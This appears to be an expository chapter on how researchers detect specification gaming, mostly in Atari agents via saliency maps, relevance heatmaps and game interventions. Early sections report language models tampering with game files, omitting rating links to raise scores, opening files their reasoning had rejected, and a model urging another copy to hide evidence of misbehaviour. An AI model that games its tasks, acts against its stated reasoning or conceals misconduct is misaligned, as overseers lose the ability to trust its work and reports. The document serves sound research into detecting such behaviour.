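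Even someone who watches the right game may need expert knowledge to recognise the exploit. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard criterion from geology. Lehman and colleagues recount that the experimenters were delighted with the high scores until an expert looked at the layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them.

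An expert watching the agent can't tell good reasons for a move from bad ones when both produce the same play. A Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle can look just like one that follows the ball, and a pinball agent can have a fault that is hard to see in replays.

Some exploits show up only when many transcripts are compared. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models as customer-service agents that were told to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model could raise its ratings by leaving out the link when the customer was angry. One missing link might be an oversight, so the researchers compared how often each model left it out for angry and for friendly customers, and took the difference as its rate of exploitation. A model that left out the link in 40% of conversations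 with angry customers and 10% of those with friendly ones would have a rate of 30%.

Reviewers can also agree on what an agent did but disagree on whether it was cheating. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) gave three language models a written description of a tic-tac-toe game and asked for their next action. The opponent had two ways to complete a line and the model could block only one, so it could not win by playing. Malmqvist's main figures count only answers in which the model chose to tamper with the game's files. But he also describes quitting to avoid a loss as a way of gaming the task, and the models often chose to quit when their instructions said they never considered a losing move.

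| Model | Tampering only | Tampering or quitting |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17.5% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini | 37.1% | 48.2% |

Quitting seems a fair response to an instruction never to consider a losing move, so the lower figures are probably better. The instructions also had a larger effect than this choice of definition. None of the models tampered without special instructions, but when told that they always found "a creative way to win", they chose to tamper 77% of the time on average.

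In Malmqvist's experiment, the models only wrote what they would do, because there was no real game for them to change. What a model writes can differ from what it does. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven failed checks, it found a colleague's designs. In the summary of its reasoning, it concluded that it shouldn't look at or copy them, but its next command opened the file. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have cleared it, so the log of actions is better evidence when the two conflict.

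Written reasoning is also a poor guide to differences between models because a model may take a fact into account without mentioning it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later models exploited their tasks more often, and more often mentioned facts that made an exploit possible, such as that an invented answer would still score well. The researchers couldn't tell whether the later models thought about these facts more or only wrote about them more.

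METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, because doing so might have taught it to hide its intentions. But OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ruling this out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

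## Examining what the agent's decisions depend on

Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained on Pong in the usual way steer by their opponent's paddle, even though their play looks sensible.

### How the enemy's paddle gives the ball away

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen and tries to hit a ball past the other player. The game's built-in opponent, which the researchers call the enemy, follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the position of its paddle also shows roughly where the ball is.

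To test how good a sign it is, the team had an agent make random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the heights was 0.996, where 1 means an exact straight-line relationship. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was 0.995, and Kendall's correlation, which compares pairs of frames, was 0.964.

A correlation of 0.996 leaves very little error. If the heights were spread evenly over a playing range of 156 pixels, their standard deviation would be $156/\sqrt{12} \approx 45$ pixels. The best straight-line guess at the ball's height from the enemy's paddle would then typically be off by

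$$45 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}.$$

The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels high, so the agent could usually return the ball without using the ball's position. The researchers suggest that an agent might even prefer to rely on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on screen, which makes the paddle more reliable.

These correlations come from random play, whereas a trained agent wins points with shots that the enemy fails to reach. But during those shots the ball is travelling away from the agent, so the agent doesn't need the ball's position.

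The scores did not reveal the problem. On a scale from −21 to 21, agents that learned from the screen image averaged 16.4, compared with 14.6 for people and −20.7 for random play. The researchers also made saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice of move. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would watch. The clue to the problem came from a different kind of agent, which the team had built so that people could read its decisions.

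### An agent with readable decisions

Delfosse and colleagues call their design a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent. It chooses each move in three stages:

1. It lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. It calculates relations from this list, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, picks the move.

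The "bottleneck" is what passes between the stages. The tree never receives the screen image, so anything that affects a move must pass through quantities that a person can name. In the game Skiing, for example, the agent turned right in one position because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

Neural networks are easier to train than trees, so the team first trained a small network to choose moves from the relations. An algorithm called VIPER then turned the network into a tree. Making the agents readable did not hurt their scores much. The versions whose inputs the researchers had trimmed by hand outscored ordinary image-based agents in seven of nine Atari games, though in Boxing they scored 69 and the image-based agents scored 90.

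The design has limits. The team took the objects' positions from the console's memory instead of detecting them in the image, and someone has to choose the properties and relations in advance. The current design can't represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man because the maze isn't an object with a position. Such an agent also can't exploit a feature that nobody listed, which is a safeguard but makes it a poor tool for discovering such exploits.

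In Pong, the untrimmed agent's decision tree based each move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This puzzled the researchers, who looked more closely at the enemy paddle's movements and found that it follows the ball. The explanation is reliable for this agent because the questions in the tree are the steps that produce the move. The tree doesn't show how an image-based agent chooses its moves, because that agent is a separate network trained on the same game. The ball and the enemy paddle are nearly interchangeable as signs of the ball's height, so different agents could rely on different ones.

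### Hiding the enemy

The team therefore ran the trained agents in a version of Pong where the opponent still plays but is invisible. Both the readable agents and the image-based ones fell to about the level of random play. Image-based agents trained with DQN did about as badly.

This shows that the agents needed to see the enemy, but it doesn't show that they ignored the ball. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at the average of the ball's height and the enemy's. In the ordinary game the two are almost equal, so it plays well. If the enemy disappears and the network treats its height as zero, a ball at height 120 sends the agent's paddle to 60, and it misses. Hiding the ball as well would help to separate the possibilities:

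| What the agent steers by | Original game | Only the enemy hidden | Only the ball hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ball | Plays well | Plays well | Fails |
| The enemy's paddle | Plays well | Fails | Plays well |
| The average of the two | Plays well | Fails | Fails |
| Whichever it can see | Plays well | Plays well | Plays well |

The collapse when the enemy is hidden rules out the first and last rows. The tree suggests that the readable agent belongs in the second row, but some of the image-based agents could belong in the third. If so, the saliency maps that marked the ball and both paddles were accurate but incomplete. They still misled anyone who took them as a sign of sensible play, because they didn't show that the agent would fail when the enemy was hidden. Delfosse and colleagues say the results call into question both the faithfulness of such maps and their level of detail, and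 the second criticism seems easier to defend.

As in other altered-game tests, the unfamiliar screen could also explain part of the drop. A second altered version reduces this problem by keeping the enemy visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, so its paddle no longer tracks the ball while the ball heads towards the agent. The researchers cite their results on both versions as evidence against trusting the maps.

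### Removing the enemy from the inputs

The readable agent is easy to repair. The researchers deleted the enemy from the list of objects and retrained, and the new agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible enemy. This also shows that an agent can win without knowing where the enemy is, since it can hit steeply angled shots that are hard for the enemy to catch.

In ordinary Pong, the repaired agents averaged 17.5 and the unrepaired ones 17.2, a difference well within the variation between runs. The repair also removed some other inputs, such as colours, so the comparison tests more than one change.

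Another fix left the enemy's position in the agent's input. An untrained agent in Pong wins a point only about once in 2,200 steps, so the team tried a bonus for keeping the paddle level with the ball, which cut the interval to about 820 steps. The bonus was mainly meant to speed up learning, but the resulting agents also did not rely on the enemy. Removing the enemy's position from the input gives a firmer guarantee, because a policy can't use information it never receives.

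### Foraging networks that ignored the food

Evolution sometimes deletes inputs by itself. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. They evolved networks whose connections could change during their lifetimes. Each network repeatedly met several kinds of object and got a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison. The researchers reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation, so that the networks would have to learn the answers instead of inheriting them.

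Lehman and colleagues, who include all three researchers, report that some of the best networks had almost no connections and hardly any internal neurons. These networks ignored most of what their sensors detected, yet they ate food and avoided poison as if they had learned to recognise both. Closer analysis showed that they relied on the strict alternation of food and poison described earlier, which let a network choose correctly by reversing its latest reward.

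Successful learning would also have produced high scores and correct choices, so it was the wiring that revealed the exploit. If no chain of connections leads from a sensor to the output, nothing the sensor detects can affect the move. But a connection may exist and make no practical difference.

This kind of proof works only for sparse networks. In a typical Atari network, every part of the screen is connected by some path to every possible move, so the wiring can't rule out any part as an influence on the agent's choice. Researchers instead have to estimate how much each part matters.

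### How a relevance heatmap works

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to Q-learning agents, which predict a reward for each possible move. The method divides the prediction for the chosen move among the pixels of the screen. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

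It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the method shares this among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one contributed. A unit $i$ in the layer below collects its shares from all the units it feeds:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$. For the Atari agents, the researchers counted only positive contributions in most layers.

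Suppose a network predicts a reward of 10 for moving left, and two units contributed 6 and 4 to that figure. Those contributions become the units' relevance. If the first unit got two thirds of its input from the ball's pixels and one third from the paddle's, and the second got all of its input from the ball's, the ball receives $4 + 4 = 8$ and the paddle receives 2. The total is still 10 because the method only redistributes relevance.

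### Pinball without flippers

One of these agents played Video Pinball at a level above human players. After long training, its heatmaps concentrated on a few high-scoring targets and no longer marked the flippers, the small levers that keep the ball from falling out at the bottom. When the researchers looked at the games where this happened, they found that the agent never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting it.

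The agent first sent the ball through a target at the top right four times, which earned an extra ball. During this stage, the heatmap also highlighted the icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes. After the fourth pass, it highlighted a target at the top left instead of the icons, and the agent repeatedly nudged the ball through that target. On a real machine, a few strong shoves would probably have ended the turn.

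Lapuschkin and colleagues are ambivalent about calling this cheating. The agent follows the rules the program enforces, but most people wouldn't recognise its play as pinball. The researchers expect it to do well until someone updates the game to limit nudging.

They also argue that heatmaps make such strategies evident from a single game, whereas reaching the same conclusions by watching alone would take many more. This is a judgement, since they give no count of games for either method, and it probably depends on the conclusion. A few replays, or a count of how often the agent presses the flipper buttons, could show that it doesn't use the flippers, but not whether the position of the flippers affects its other moves, which is what the heatmap is about.

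Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow too. The team's program sorts large numbers of heatmaps into groups with similar patterns, so a person can inspect one group at a time. It works on heatmaps from Atari games and photographs.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Good players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so the ball gets behind the wall and knocks out many bricks on its own. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to track how agents learned this strategy.

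They trained six networks and saved 200 versions of each. All the versions then received the same recorded screens from a game by a fully trained agent. For each object, the team calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on the object}}{\text{relevance on the whole screen}} \times \frac{\text{area of the screen}}{\text{area of the object}}.$$

A value of 1 means the object has as much relevance as an average patch of its size. If a ball covering 0.5% of the screen had 20% of the relevance, its value would be 40.

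The ball's relevance rose first, before the networks could play passably. The paddle's relevance rose a few rounds later, where each round is 100,000 training updates. The tunnel's relevance began to rise after roughly 40 rounds and levelled off at about 80. This gives a plausible picture of how the strategy developed, which the average score alone wouldn't have provided. The ball's early rise also shows that a map can mark the right object before the agent has learned how to respond to it.

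The choice of method affects which features appear important. When the researchers repeated the analysis with gradient maps, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each pixel, the maps did not highlight the tunnel at all. They take this as evidence in favour of relevance heatmaps. It could equally mean that the two methods measure different things, and a heatmap's agreement with the tunnel explanation isn't enough to show which method better identifies what the agent's decisions depend on.

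The team also found a fault that ordinary testing would hide. When the fully trained agent lost a ball with its paddle far to one side, it kept trying to move further that way and never pressed the button to launch a new ball. The standard set-up replaces 10% of the agent's choices with random ones, which usually got it unstuck, but the game stalled when the team removed them.

### The case for saliency maps

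Relevance propagation leaves the screen as it is, but other methods change the picture and record how the network responds. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small patch of the current frame at a time. If $u$ is the network's list of raw scores for the possible moves, and $u'$ is the list after blurring, the saliency of the patch is

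$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u' \rVert^2.$$

For example, if blurring the ball changes the score for "up" from 2 to 1 and the score for "down" from 0.5 to 1.5, the saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$.

Their best evidence comes from an exploit they planted themselves. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three games and trained agents to copy the moves of an expert agent. The hints revealed the expert's most likely move to one group of agents and were random for a control group. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games.

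The researchers knew which agents could use the hints, so they could check the maps against the right answer. The task was fairly easy, though, because the hints were separate from everything else on the screen. In Pong, a good player might watch the exploited object anyway.

The team also showed two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still didn't pick the right agent, even though the maps highlighted the hint pixels.

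Greydanus and colleagues had also examined Pong, seven years before the work with the hidden enemy. Their agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted very little besides the agent's own paddle, and it didn't highlight the ball. They concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that worked because the game and the opponent were so predictable.

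They may well have been right, but the map isn't enough to show it. Their agent had a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurred only the current one. Even if the agent was following the ball closely, it could have ignored a brief blur because it remembered where the ball was heading. An agent that can use either of two cues causes the same problem here as in altered-game tests. For both reasons, an object the map leaves unmarked may still be important to the agent.

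### The case against reading maps as causes

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers on reinforcement learning, 11 used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about an agent's behaviour. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence, and for one of the three that evidence was more saliency maps.

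Some of the claims were hard to test even in principle. For example, it's unclear what observation would disprove the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the game state directly. In Breakout, the map strongly marked a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the marking should move with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when they shifted the bricks left and stronger when they shifted them right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the marking.

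This refutes the general claim that the agent aims at any tunnel. The agent might still aim at tunnels on one side, since an agent that always digs there would have no reason to recognise a tunnel elsewhere. The experiment also measured how the map changed after the move, but recording where the agent sent the ball would have tested the claim about aiming more directly.

The second test used Amidar, a game where the player moves along a network of paths and avoids enemies. The saliency map often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move. The researchers froze the displayed score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's rewards fell by varying amounts, often because it died early, while the saliency of the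 score stayed close to its usual pattern.

The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, which is surprising because a person doesn't need to see the score to play Amidar. But the map gave little indication of how much reward the agent would lose from each change. Across the different changes, the correlation between the loss of reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.274.

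The third test checked an impression from watching the maps that enemies near the player were more salient. The researchers compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency in 1,000 recorded frames, where a negative correlation would support the impression. They then moved enemies nearer or farther away.

| Enemy | Correlation in recorded play | Correlation when researchers moved it |
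|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

(The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2 in recorded play, but the significance level beside it fits −0.030, so this looks like a misplaced decimal.)

In recorded play, enemy 4 shows a modest correlation in the expected direction, far too large to be chance, so the paper's text slightly overstates the result when it says there was none. The correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled the distance, so something else in the game had probably been varying with distance. Someone who had studied only recordings of enemy 4 would have drawn the wrong conclusion with considerable statistical confidence.

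### Testing a claim about dependence

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Atrey and colleagues accept saliency maps as a source of hypotheses, and the maps have produced at least one useful one. In Ms. Pac-Man, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps of some weak agents didn't mark the ghosts, so they examined the scoring and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. Their hint-pixel result is convincing because they controlled which agents could benefit from the hints.

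Blurring a patch of the screen is also an intervention, but an intervention should fit the claim being tested. A blur tests how the network reacts to a blurred screen, which the game would never produce. Testing whether the agent aims at tunnels, or reads the ball's height from the enemy's paddle, requires changing those objects in the game. The wiring of a sparse network can rule out a dependence on an object without such a test, but the object being unmarked in a heatmap is not enough to rule it out.

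Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind on a program that classified photographs. Its heatmaps suggested that it recognised horses by a copyright tag found on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing the tag greatly lowered the program's confidence in the label "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari made the program label it a horse. The same approach would work in pinball. If the agent's decisions don't depend on the flippers, erasing them from the screen should leave its play unchanged.

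Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which accidentally change relevant features besides the intended one. For example, moving the player's character in Amidar changes its distance from every enemy.

For Pong, moving the enemy's paddle would be more informative than hiding it. Suppose the ball is at height 120 and the tester moves the enemy's paddle to 60. An agent that follows the ball should go to about 120, one that follows the enemy should go to about 60, and one that averages the two heights should go to about 90. The tester would need to consider only the agent's first few moves after the change, because moving the paddle also affects whether the enemy returns the next shot.
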